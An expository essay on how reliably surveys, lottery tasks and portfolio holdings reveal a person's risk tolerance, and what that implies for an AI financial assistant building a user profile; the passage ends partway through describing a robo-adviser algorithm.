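Bakshi and colleagues estimate that error accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in how people's answers changed between 2007 and 2009. The calculation compares the two-year correlation of 0.47 with the correlation the question might have over a short gap. If the spread of answers stays the same, the variation in the changes is proportional to one minus the correlation, or 0.53 here. If the short-gap reliability is 0.57, as in the six-month retest, error contributes 0.43 of that 0.53, or about 80%. If it is 0.68, the average for propensity measures in the Basel and Berlin study, error contributes 0.32, or 60%. The estimate is only a rough guide because it uses a reliability from a different question and a different population.

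An older line of research uses a question with much larger stakes. The US Health and Retirement Study asks people in their fifties and older to imagine a job that guarantees their current family income for life. They can swap it for one with a 50:50 chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. The survey then asks those who accept about a cut of half, and those who refuse about a cut of 20%. Later rounds added cuts of 10% and 75%, which gave six categories of response.

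In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) compared the answers of 693 people who responded to the same question about risk tolerance in 1992 and 1994. Almost half changed category, and the correlation between the two years' answers was 0.27. Their statistical model treats any change in a person's answers as error. It treats what stays the same as true tolerance, except for any lasting quirk in how she reads the question. They estimate that true differences in tolerance account for only about 18% of the variation in answers.

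Correcting for this changes the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, that an answer implies. Taken literally, accepting even the 75% cut implies a γ below about 0.3, but Kimball and colleagues' corrected estimate is 4.0. Refusing even the 10% cut implies a γ above 7.7, and the corrected estimate is 10.4. In the earlier example of a 50:50 chance of living on 50 or 150 thousand a year, the gamble is worth about 96 thousand a year to someone with a γ of 0.3 and about 62 thousand to someone with a γ of 4. An assistant that took the boldest answer at face value would badly overestimate the risk that most people who give it will accept.

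The correction assumes that tolerance never changes, so any real change in those two years inflates the error. *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?* (Sahm, 2007) relaxed this assumption with a model that let tolerance vary with age, income, health, job loss, the state of the economy and other recorded circumstances. It used 18,625 answers from 12,003 people aged 45 to 70 between 1992 and 2002. Lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation that these circumstances could explain, and changes over time accounted for the other 27%.

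That 73% is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because it describes only a small part of the variation in people's answers. Based on the standard deviations Sahm reports, the recorded characteristics explain only about 5% of that variation. About another 17% comes from lasting differences between people that the data don't explain. The remaining 78% doesn't persist between interviews, and Sahm's model treats all of it as error.

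Some evidence supports that reading. People who had not finished high school, or who tended to answer probability questions with 0, 50 or 100, gave answers about the gamble that varied more from one interview to the next, as one would expect if many of them found it hard to work out. But Sahm also warns that the supposed error may include short-lived shifts in tolerance that affect what people do. Interviews two or more years apart can't separate such shifts from error. That would take repeated questions over days and weeks, which an assistant that talks to its user every day is unusually well placed to ask.

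### Age, experience and crises

Retest correlations don't detect changes that everyone shares, such as those that come with age. Studies that Mata and colleagues cite followed the same people over time and found that their self-reported willingness to take risks declined on average as they got older.

Sahm estimates that risk tolerance falls by 1.7% with each year of age. At that rate, a person with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 would reach about 2.4 after ten years. An assistant could adjust for this change automatically, but it is small compared with the error in a single answer.

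The economy has a larger effect over short periods. When an index of American consumers' confidence rose by ten points, risk tolerance in Sahm's data rose by 9%. Tolerance rose by an estimated 36% during the boom from 1992 to 2000 and fell by 15% between May 2002 and February 2003. These effects seem to fade quickly, because confidence a year before the interview had no detectable connection with people's answers. *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?* (Yao and Curl, 2011) likewise found that tolerance in the Health and Retirement Study tends to rise and fall with stock market returns.

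Research on generations suggests that some economic experiences have a much longer effect. Malmendier and Nagel, whose 2011 study Mata and colleagues cite, found differences in risk-taking between people who had lived through different economic conditions. Consistent with this, Sahm found that people born between 1937 and 1941 were 16% more risk-tolerant than those born between 1931 and 1936, who were closer to the Great Depression. Short and lasting effects don't necessarily conflict, since a monthly dip in confidence may soon pass while a childhood in a depression has a lasting effect. If a user answers during a crash, the assistant should ask again in a year if the effect fades, but revise the profile if it lasts.

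The largest shift comes from a study of the 2008 financial crisis. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) surveyed clients of a large Italian bank in 2007 and 666 of them again in June 2009. The share who wanted "low return and no risk" from their investments rose from 16% to 43%. Clients typically valued a 50:50 chance of winning €10,000 or nothing the same as a certain €4,000 in 2007, but only €2,500 in 2009.

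Guiso and colleagues found little in the clients' circumstances to explain their increased caution. Those with exceptionally large losses became more cautious about the gamble than others, but caution also increased substantially among people who had lost nothing. Pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were fairly safe, changed as much as everyone else. The researchers suspect that fear was the cause, so they tested whether it could have this effect by showing some students five minutes of a brutal horror film. The viewers demanded 27% more compensation for taking a gamble than students who hadn't seen the film, and the effect came entirely from those who disliked horror films.

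The experiment shows that a few unpleasant minutes can change people's answers about money, but it can't show that fear moved the bank's clients. Some of the clients also expected different returns from the stock market after the crash, so their answers about investments may reflect a change in risk perception. The €10,000 gamble is less open to this objection because its odds were fixed. Changes in the two measures correlated at just 0.12, so an increase in a client's caution about investing barely predicted an increase in her caution about the gamble.

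Two other surveys from the same period found much less change. Weber and Klement describe a survey of British brokerage clients whose accounts of their own attitudes to risk hardly changed. Guiso and colleagues suggest that this survey started too late, when the crisis had already made people nervous. That can't explain the result of the Survey of Consumer Finances, which also began in 2007 and whose average answer on a four-level scale moved only from 1.72 to 1.83. The Italian question was modelled on the American one, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference either. The Italians all had at least €10,000 with the bank, while the American survey covered households in general, including many with little to lose in the markets. That may explain some of the difference, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

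Personal misfortunes change risk tolerance less than one might expect. In Sahm's main analysis, the estimated drop in risk tolerance was 6% after a job loss and 9% after a serious diagnosis, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Among people who answered every round of the survey, the estimated drop after a diagnosis was 15% and statistically significant. People who would later lose a job were already 19% more risk-tolerant than those who never did, perhaps because they had chosen less secure careers. A study that surveyed people only after a job loss could mistake this difference for an effect of losing the job. *Personal life events and individual risk preferences*, a Dutch study of marriage, parenthood and employment, warns against underestimating such events but adds that the evidence is not yet robust. It suggests measuring people's preferences again after a major event.

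*Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) proposes a model that could reconcile these findings, in which each person's risk tolerance varies around a personal average. That average is fairly stable but can change with age or after an economic crisis or natural disaster. Emotions, stress and depleted self-control temporarily move the person above or below it. For most decisions that last years, such as how to invest a pension, an assistant needs to know the average, but a single answer reflects the person's risk tolerance at that moment, plus any measurement error from the question.

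### What one answer is worth

Suppose the user rates her willingness to take financial risks at 8 out of 10, and the average person answers 5. Some people who answer 8 really are an 8, but more of them are moderately bold people whose error happened to push them upwards than very bold people whose error pushed them down, simply because moderately bold people are more common. The best estimate therefore lies between her answer and the average. Bakshi and colleagues use a formula that Truman Kelley published in 1927 for interpreting educational tests:

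estimate = mean + reliability × (answer − mean)

With a reliability of 0.57, her answer of 8 gives an estimated true score of 5 + 0.57 × 3, or 6.7. If answers follow a bell curve and vary as much as those to the German panel's general question, her true score is probably between about 4.4 and 9.0. The assistant can be about 92% sure that she is more willing to take risks than average, but it can't tell whether she is slightly or far more willing.

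The formula can also estimate a user's tolerance today from an old answer if the assistant replaces the reliability with the retest correlation for the time elapsed. Using the average correlations for self-descriptions, an 8 from this morning becomes 6.8 and an 8 from five years ago becomes 6.5. Most of the uncertainty was already present when the user answered, so discarding an answer merely because it is old would waste information. An 8 from a lottery task five years ago, with a correlation of 0.2, would become 5.6. These figures assume that the average risk tolerance has stayed the same. After a market crash or a decade of ageing, the assistant would need to adjust that average as well.

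The choice of average matters too. In the Dutch survey by Bokern and colleagues, people rated their willingness to take financial risks at 4.3 on average, which would bring an 8 down to 6.4. An assistant that knows more about the user can compare her with similar people instead of with everyone. The weight on her answer then becomes:

weight = (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in answers that the known facts predict. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, age, education, income and wealth predict 21% of the variation, and the reliability of the answers is 0.47. The weight on a person's own answer is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about a third. The answer counts for less when these facts are known because they account for part of the true differences between people but none of the error, so error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

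This is the best guess across everyone who gave the same answer, but it can be unfair to an individual. If the user is an 8, the formula will consistently make her look more cautious than she is. It also treats a sincere statement about her own wishes as an unreliable measurement. Gathering more answers reduces the problem because the assistant can then give more weight to what she says.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much the reliability improves when an assistant averages k answers:

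reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one answer. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that three questions with a reliability of 0.47 would together reach 0.73.

| Questions averaged | Reliability if one question has 0.47 | Reliability if one question has 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
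| 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

At a reliability of 0.73, a score of 8 would shrink only to 7.2. A typical behavioural task, with a reliability of 0.25, would need about eight repetitions to match the reliability of three such questions. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one, which supports the general principle that repeated measurement improves reliability.

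The formula assumes that the questions are parallel, meaning that they all measure the same tolerance equally well and that their errors are independent. Asking the same question three times in a row doesn't meet this assumption, because the user will remember her earlier answers. Even waiting a year between attempts doesn't remove every error. Kimball and colleagues found that people tend to repeat the same error when they answer a particular version of the income gamble. For the original wording, these lasting errors varied as much between people as true tolerance did. However many answers to that version an assistant averaged, true tolerance would therefore account for at most about half of the variation between people. An assistant would learn more by asking about the same kind of risk in different words, on different days.

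## Is there one underlying risk tolerance to find?

Different measures of risk tolerance often disagree about the same user, and her answer to a single question may change within months. Better questions could eventually uncover her risk tolerance if she has a definite one. Otherwise, the number the assistant stores describes little beyond how she answered a questionnaire.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the disagreement. People may have one general trait that existing measures capture poorly, or they may have different attitudes to different kinds of risk. They may form a preference only when someone asks for one. Or they may find the lotteries hard to evaluate, so that their choices reflect confusion more than preference. More than one of these can be true, but each is a different reason for an assistant to change what it asks.

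### One trait and noisy measures

Mata and colleagues argue that people have a general risk preference alongside narrower ones. The main evidence is R, the general factor that Frey and colleagues found in self-descriptions and reported habits. Short-term changes in how much risk someone takes don't rule out such a trait. People's ranking on intelligence tests, for example, stays much the same for decades, even though a lack of sleep can sharply lower someone's score on a given day.

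The main objection to a single underlying risk tolerance comes from paid tasks. In Bokern and colleagues' Dutch data, the correlation between paid tasks and self-ratings was at most 0.39, even after correcting for noise. If noise were the only reason the measures disagreed, the corrected correlation should have been much higher.

One possible reply is that the two kinds of measure are about different things. As Mata and colleagues explain, psychologists usually define risk preference as a willingness to do rewarding things that could cause harm, such as taking drugs. Economists usually mean a willingness to accept more variable returns, even if every possible outcome is a gain. In Holt and Laury's list, for example, the worst outcome is winning 10 cents. On this view, the trait is narrower because it covers what people report about themselves but not how they choose between lotteries.

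### Separate attitudes to separate risks

The user may really feel differently about the risks of investing, having surgery and climbing mountains. In the Dutch survey, the correlation between willingness to take financial risks and willingness to take health risks was 0.70 after correction for noise. Squaring this gives 0.49, so about half of the variation in people's attitudes to health risks is unrelated to their attitudes to financial ones, and noise can't explain that half if the correction worked.

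People's stated willingness to take risks might instead reflect how dangerous they think an activity is. Someone who has climbed since childhood may regard walking along an exposed ridge as fairly safe, while her neighbour thinks it could be fatal. If both would accept the same chance of a serious fall, they have the same risk tolerance, even though the climber will describe herself as much more willing to take risks outdoors. An assistant can partly separate perception from tolerance by asking how dangerous the user thinks the ridge is before asking whether she would walk along it.

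It is also unclear how finely to divide people's attitudes to risk. Alcoa employees' pension choices were almost unrelated to their insurance choices, even though both are financial decisions. If every decision needed its own risk tolerance, knowing a user's tolerance for one decision would not help an assistant predict another. The correlation of 0.70 suggests that attitudes are not that fragmented, at least in self-ratings.

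### Preferences formed on the spot

Suppose an assistant offers a user two bets. One gives her a 90% chance of winning $10, and the other gives her a 30% chance of winning $30. Both pay $9 on average. She chooses the 90% bet. The assistant then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, and she says $8.50 for the 90% bet and $12 for the 30% bet.

No value of the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, fits both answers. Because the averages are equal, choosing the less variable bet implies a γ above zero, while putting a higher price on the long shot implies a γ below zero. Her answers could also cost her money if she is willing to trade at the prices she named. A trader could sell her the long shot for $12, let her swap it for the 90% bet, and buy that back for $8.50, leaving her $3.50 poorer with no bet.

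The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, now called preference reversal, in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet over it. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. A common explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. On this view, the user has no ranking of the two bets until a question leads her to form one, and the form of the question influences her ranking.

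But a conflict between two methods doesn't prove there is no underlying preference. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) models people as evaluating lotteries through imprecise mental impressions of the numbers. The model implies that risk attitudes should depend more on the size of the stakes when people name a dollar value than when they choose between two options. The two methods could therefore disagree about someone whose underlying goals never changed.

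The stability of self-descriptions over many years is another difficulty for the theory, because it would be surprising if people invented their answers from nothing each time. A defender can reply that people construct them from lasting materials, such as memories and a view of what kind of person they are. That seems plausible for a question like "are you a risk-taker?", which most people have considered before, whereas few have considered what they would charge for a 30% chance of $30.

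### Caution or difficulty?

Many people refuse small bets at favourable odds. This is hard to explain with expected utility theory, because winning or losing a few dollars hardly changes anyone's wealth. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that people refuse these bets because of how they perceive numbers.

In their model, a person who reads an amount of money X forms an impression of it equal to log X plus a random error. Because she can't fully trust this impression, her best guess lies between it and the amounts she normally expects, much as Kelley's formula moves an extreme test score towards the average. The weight she gives to the impression is:

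β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ is the spread of the amounts she expects, on a log scale, and ν is the size of the random error. If she must choose between a sure amount C and a probability p of winning X, she takes the gamble half the time when:

X / C = (1/p)^(1/β)

Someone who perceives numbers perfectly has a β of 1, so a 50% chance of $20 is worth the same to her as a sure $10. If her β is 0.9, the prize has to be $21.60 to match the sure $10, and if it is 0.8, the prize has to be $23.78. She looks more risk-averse as β falls, even though she only wants to win as much as possible on average.

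Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University. Each made several hundred choices between a sure amount of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of winning an equal or larger amount. The same choices were repeated in random order. How often students took the gamble depended mainly on the ratio between the two amounts, not their absolute size, as the formula implies. Students who chose more randomly also tended to look more risk-averse. Khaw and colleagues cite a replication by Garcia and colleagues, which found that random choice and apparent risk aversion were both related to how imprecisely people judged numbers in a separate test.

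The model is meant for quick, intuitive judgments about small sums. Someone who works out the averages on paper should not show the bias. The model also doesn't explain why Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when the cash prizes were much larger.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compares how people value lotteries with how they value versions with the risk removed. In one task, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 each and ten empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50. Valuing the mirror at less than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever a person's risk tolerance.

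Participants often made such mistakes. People usually overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and do the opposite with losses. In Oprea's main experiment, this pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. How strongly people showed prospect-theory patterns (these, plus extra weight on losses) in lotteries had a 0.62 correlation with how strongly they showed them in mirrors, and only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea also found that switching between two standard ways of asking people for a valuation changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, which is also evidence that people form preferences as they answer.

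In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The others mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. Simonsohn adds on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 3% did so in earlier experiments.

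Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply with feedback. Even among participants who made no errors on these questions, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the predicted direction, and mistakes in valuing mirrors still predicted how people valued lotteries. The critics had used medians, while Oprea used means. Both results can hold if the typical careful participant valued the mirrors correctly while a sizeable minority made large mistakes, mostly in the same direction.

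Newer and larger experiments mostly support the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 people. In the lottery tasks, participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble. In the riskless tasks, they chose between a plainly stated amount and one they had to calculate. Someone who always picked the higher average payoff would take the plain amount half the time.

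| Experiment | Chose the plain amount over a lottery | Chose it in the riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants simply chose | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| A format like Oprea's, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

Most of the apparent risk aversion in the riskless tasks disappeared once people noticed there was no risk, but their caution about real lotteries hardly changed. When participants described the options first, those who mistook a riskless task for a risky one chose the plain amount 71% of the time, and those who didn't chose it 53% of the time.

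The average person's dislike of gambles is therefore probably not just confusion, but an individual's lottery score may still be unreliable. When participants had to describe the options first, about a quarter of the wrong choices in riskless tasks came from people who had described the options correctly, so checking that a user understands the rules won't catch every error. Differences between people's scores may also come largely from mistakes, even if people are cautious on average.

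### How errors imitate a taste for risk

Random errors can push a score in a particular direction. Suppose a user stops paying attention and picks at random in a list of ten choices between a safe and a risky option. On average, she takes the safe option five times. She looks risk-averse if someone who cares only about the average payoff would take it twice on that list, and risk-seeking if that person would take it eight times.

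The same thing happens when people state prices, as Simonsohn explains on Data Colada. If the user prices a 10% chance of $25 by picking a random value between $0 and $25, her answer will average $12.50, far above the bet's average payout of $2.50. Taken literally, that price implies a γ of about −2.3, an extreme appetite for risk. If she prices a 90% chance of $25 the same way, her average answer implies a γ of about 0.85, which is fairly cautious. Because she answered at random, the assistant can't infer her risk tolerance from either estimate.

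Random errors may explain a long dispute about whether more intelligent people take more risks. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) describes an experiment by Andersson and colleagues in which the answer depended on the task. People with lower cognitive ability appeared more risk-averse than others when 80% of the possible responses indicated risk aversion, but less risk-averse when only half did. They probably made more random errors, and random choices on the balanced task look roughly risk-neutral, which is less risk-averse than most people really are.

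In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from 30 studies, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They concluded that the apparent links came from tasks in which errors look like a particular risk preference. They argue that random choices tend to look risk-seeking in most tasks.

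Lilleholt's own meta-analysis, which covered 97 studies with 90,723 participants, found that people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less risk-averse when choosing between possible gains. It found no link when losses were involved, and the design of the task didn't consistently affect the results. In both reviews, any real relationship is weak, but they differ on how much of it comes from task design.

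Errors can also mislead an assistant that compares one user's answers over time. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues warn that anything that increases errors, such as reduced attention, can look like a change in preferences. If a user answers carefully on Sunday morning and hurriedly on Thursday night, her measured risk tolerance may shift even though she would accept the same risks.

### What the measures predict

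A measure that captures something real should help predict what people do elsewhere. Dohmen and colleagues compared their general question with several other measures and found it the best all-round predictor of behaviour. It was related to every behaviour they examined, whereas a standard question about a hypothetical lottery was not related to all of them. For any one behaviour, the best predictor was usually the question about that area of life.

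They also gave 450 adults a lottery task with real money, and answers to the general question predicted their choices. This result may conflict less than it seems to with Chapman and colleagues' finding that self-ratings and lottery valuations correlate at only 0.13 after correction for noise, because even a modest relationship can be statistically detectable with a few hundred people.

In a Dutch study, Charness and colleagues found that the risk measures they tested were related to participants' financial decisions in the experiment, but not to the risky behaviour they examined outside it.

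Even a measure that predicts behaviour may reveal little about one person. In Bokern and colleagues' data, a one-standard-deviation rise in the financial self-rating was associated with an 11-percentage-point rise in the chance of owning investments. If 30% of people with an average rating owned investments, about 41% of people with a rating one standard deviation higher would. A bank could then expect about 1,100 more investors among 10,000 clients with the higher rating than among 10,000 with the average one. But an assistant that had only a user's higher rating to go on should still guess that the user owns no investments, and it would be wrong about 41% of the time.

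That calculation uses an effect corrected for noise in the ratings. About two-thirds of their variation is reliable, so a single answer would probably shift the chance by only 7 to 9 percentage points.

The same limit applies to correlations. With a correlation of 0.35, Grable's threshold, a user who scores one standard deviation above average has about a 65% chance of being above average in the behaviour, if both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 58%, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

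The German results fit best with a general disposition combined with more specific ones, and they give little support to treating lottery choices as the truer measure. But they don't show that the general disposition is risk tolerance. A smoker may call herself a risk-taker because she smokes, and an investor may report a high tolerance because she thinks shares are safe. Studies that measure risk preference first and then track what people do would provide better evidence, but Mata and colleagues noted in 2018 that there were still few of them.

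### What this means for an assistant

If the user has a general trait and the measures are noisy, the assistant should average several answers. Averaging helps only when the errors cancel out, though. If she prices a hundred different 90% chances at random, the average will still give the same misleading γ of 0.85, and the assistant will become more confident in it.

The evidence that people's attitudes to risk differ by area is strong enough to justify separate profiles for money, health and outdoor risks. The assistant can use the user's general self-rating until it has asked about a specific area.

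If the user has no settled preference, further measurement won't find one. She has probably never had to decide what chance of lasting pain she would accept for a good chance of relief. The assistant could describe the back operation by how often it helps and how often it makes things worse, then ask whether her answer stays the same. If it changes, she needs to see the conflict and think about it, because an average of the two answers may be a position she has never held. The assistant would also influence the preference it later stores, so it should record how it put the question.

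Confusion is the easiest problem to check for, and the assistant should check for it before asking anything else about lotteries. It could ask whether the user would rather have $20 or 90% of $25, with either amount paid for certain. If she chooses the $20, the assistant should explain that 90% of $25 is $22.50 instead of recording her as cautious.

Asking how confident she feels is a poor substitute for such a check. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were not fully confident in a choice between lotteries, the main reasons suggested a possible flaw in the decision in only 22% of cases. In half of the cases, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. A user who says she is unsure about moving her savings into shares may therefore understand the choice well.

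## What can be inferred from what a user does?

An assistant connected to a user's accounts could look at what she has done with her money instead of asking her questions. Her choices had consequences, observing them takes none of her time, and the record grows every month. *Understanding Customer Risk Adjustment in Commercial Banks* describes customers' risk preferences as hard for banks to measure at scale and over time, and proposes estimating them from behavioural data that banks already hold. Records can also capture reactions that a questionnaire misses. As Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues point out in *Robo-advising* (2019), someone who imagines a heavy loss doesn't feel what she would feel if she lost the money.

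Users with very different attitudes to risk can make the same choice. How much a user holds in shares depends on her risk tolerance, what she expects shares to earn, how risky she thinks they are, which investments she can buy, and whether she has looked at the account since opening it.

### One portfolio, many values of γ

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth investors should hold in stocks. In its simplest form, his rule is:

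stock share = expected excess return / (γ × variance)

The excess return is what stocks earn above a safe asset, and the variance is the square of their volatility. An assistant that sees the stock share can turn the rule round to estimate the risk-aversion coefficient, γ:

γ = expected excess return / (stock share × variance)

Suppose a user holds 60% of her savings in stocks, and stock volatility is 18% a year, a variance of 0.0324. Inferring her risk tolerance from these figures also requires knowing how much more she expects stocks to return than a safe asset, which her account doesn't show.

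| Excess return she expects | γ implied by a 60% stock share |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 8% | 4.1 |

All three expectations are reasonable, but the lifetime-income gamble described earlier is worth about 80 thousand a year to someone with a γ of 1.5 and about 62 thousand to someone with a γ of 4.1. Her view of volatility also matters. If she expects 5% but thinks volatility is 25%, her γ is about 1.3 instead of 2.6.

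The assistant may also see only part of her wealth. If the connected account holds £50,000, including £30,000 in stocks, and she has another £150,000 on deposit at a bank she hasn't connected, her true stock share is 15%. With an expected excess return of 5%, that implies a γ of about 10.

### Asking what she expects

An assistant could address this by asking the user what return she expects and putting her answer into the formula. Beliefs differ enough between people to matter. In *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*, Egan, MacKay and Yang estimate that differences in expectations account for twice as much of the variation in American workplace pension holdings from 2009 to 2019 as differences in risk aversion. However, they used an economic model to infer those expectations from the holdings, so their estimate is only reliable if the model correctly separates expectations from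 risk aversion.

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) asked investors what returns they expected and matched the answers to their accounts. Investors who expected an extra percentage point of return held, on average, only about 0.7 percentage points more in stocks. Merton's rule predicts a difference of about 12 points for someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 2.6. The response varied with wealth, attention, confidence and how often people traded.

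An investor who expects 8% and one who expects 3% would typically differ by only 3.5 points in their stock shares, so both might hold roughly 60% in stocks. The formula would then give the optimist a γ of 4.1 and the pessimist a γ of 1.5. An assistant using it would label optimists as cautious and pessimists as bold, because people act on their expectations much less than the formula assumes.

Stated beliefs are also noisy. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed people's expectations twice, six months apart, and repeated the same questions within each session to measure the error. The correlation over six months was 0.34 in the raw answers and 0.58 after correcting for this error, which implies a reliability of about 0.59 for a single round. That is close to the average reliability of people's descriptions of their own risk tolerance. An assistant that estimates γ by dividing a stated belief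 by a stock share will therefore carry this error into its estimate.

Watching a portfolio change over time doesn't isolate risk tolerance either. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* combined brokerage records with monthly surveys and found that good past returns raised investors' return expectations, lowered their perception of risk and raised their risk tolerance. If a user buys more shares after a good year, all three may have changed, so an assistant can't attribute the purchase to risk tolerance alone.

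### Portfolios that nobody chose

Many people hold whatever investments their employer or bank gave them, so their holdings can be a misleading guide to their risk tolerance. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024) measured how misleading in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, using records from more than 600 American 401(k) pension plans. Only 16% of the investors actively changed where their contributions went in a given year.

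Choukhmane and de Silva compared employees hired in the year before and the year after a firm changed its default investment. At six firms, the default changed from a money market fund, which holds no stocks, to a target-date fund, which holds mostly stocks when people are young and fewer as they approach retirement. Of the employees whose default contained no stocks, 42% moved into stocks within a year, while only 5% of those whose default contained stocks moved out. If the two groups had similar preferences, and the default didn't change them, at least 42% and at most 95% of these employees wanted to hold stocks. With further assumptions about the people who never made an active choice, Choukhmane and de Silva estimate that 94% did.

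They then fitted an economic model of lifetime saving to a larger comparison, in which 191 firms began automatically enrolling new employees in a target-date fund. Previously, new employees had to sign up for the pension themselves.

| Model and employees | Estimated γ |
|---|---|
| No cost of changing a portfolio, employees who had to sign up | 19 |
| No cost of changing a portfolio, employees enrolled automatically | About 2 |
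| Cost of $156 for each change, both groups together | 2.54 |

An assistant that ignored inertia would conclude that people hired a few months apart by the same firms had very different attitudes to risk. The $156 includes the effort of thinking about the decision as well as any actual expense, and it makes doing nothing look sensible. Under Merton's rule, with an expected excess return of 5%, someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 2.54 would hold about 61% in stocks. Holding none costs her the equivalent of a sure 1.5% a year, or $30 a year on a new account of $2,000.

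The estimate of 2.54 is for a whole workforce, and the researchers could make it only because they saw similar people under different defaults. An assistant usually sees one user under one default. Her choice is informative if she moved away from the default, but if she stayed, she may have liked it or never thought about it. Choukhmane and de Silva found that employees who left either default chose similar stock shares, which suggests that active choices depend little on the starting point. An assistant should therefore check whether the user has ever changed an allocation before inferring her risk tolerance from it.

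Limited access hides preferences too. A user without savings or a pension plan holds no stocks, whatever her risk tolerance. Most automated services don't let clients borrow to invest, so their clients can't hold more than 100% in stocks. With an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 18%, every client with risk aversion γ below about 1.5 would hold exactly 100%, and the assistant couldn't tell them apart.

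### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

These influences cannot be separated using behaviour alone, however much data there is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

One model describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Only the resulting behaviour is visible. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose the user sells all her shares after the market falls by 30%. She may be cautious and have acted sensibly, or she may be bold and have panicked. She may even want to lose money but consistently choose actions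 that work against that goal.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the user wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, which makes her perfectly rational by definition. Both are short because they require little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Reversing both her wants and her planning adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity also can't rule out that she wants to lose money.

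The proof allows planners that nobody would take seriously, and the argument that realistic explanations are more complex is informal. In practice, anyone would dismiss the idea that the user wants to lose money, but doing so relies on an assumption about people that didn't come from observing her trades. Deciding whether she is cautious or panicked takes a further assumption, and both of those explanations are realistic. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they define what counts as a mistake.

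Both accounts predict that she will sell in the next crash, so an assistant that only had to predict her next sale would not have to choose between them. An assistant that gives her advice does need to choose, because it should probably suggest fewer shares if she is cautious but help her keep her shares if she panicked.

Some extra information does help:

- **Designed choices.** If the assistant states the odds and the payments, it doesn't have to guess what the user believes about them. The price is that it inherits the low reliability of lottery tasks.
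- **Changes in circumstances.** A new default or a newly available fund can show whether people wanted what they held before, as it did in the pension study.
- **Known mistakes.** Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that estimates specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. An assistant that treats all errors as random will instead mistake a repeated error for a preference.
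- **The user's own judgement.** If she said in a calm year that she wanted to stay invested through any crash, the assistant has a reason to treat the later sale as a mistake. This isn't decisive, because people's views of their own rationality also change with how someone asks.

The assistant must also account for its own influence on the user's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. Similarly, if an assistant recommends a 60% stock share and the user accepts it, the γ of 2.6 that the assistant infers mostly reflects its own recommendation.

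### Learning from portfolio choices

Robo-advisers, which are automated investment managers, usually estimate risk tolerance with an online questionnaire. Alsabah and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns it from portfolio choices instead, and tested it in simulation. Each month it does the following:

1. It identifies the state of the market, which has low, medium or high volatility. The investor may have a different risk aversion in each.
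2. If it has asked her fewer than a set number of times in this state, it asks her to choose a portfolio. This costs her the equivalent of 0.08% of her investment, based on an hour's wages for a typical client.
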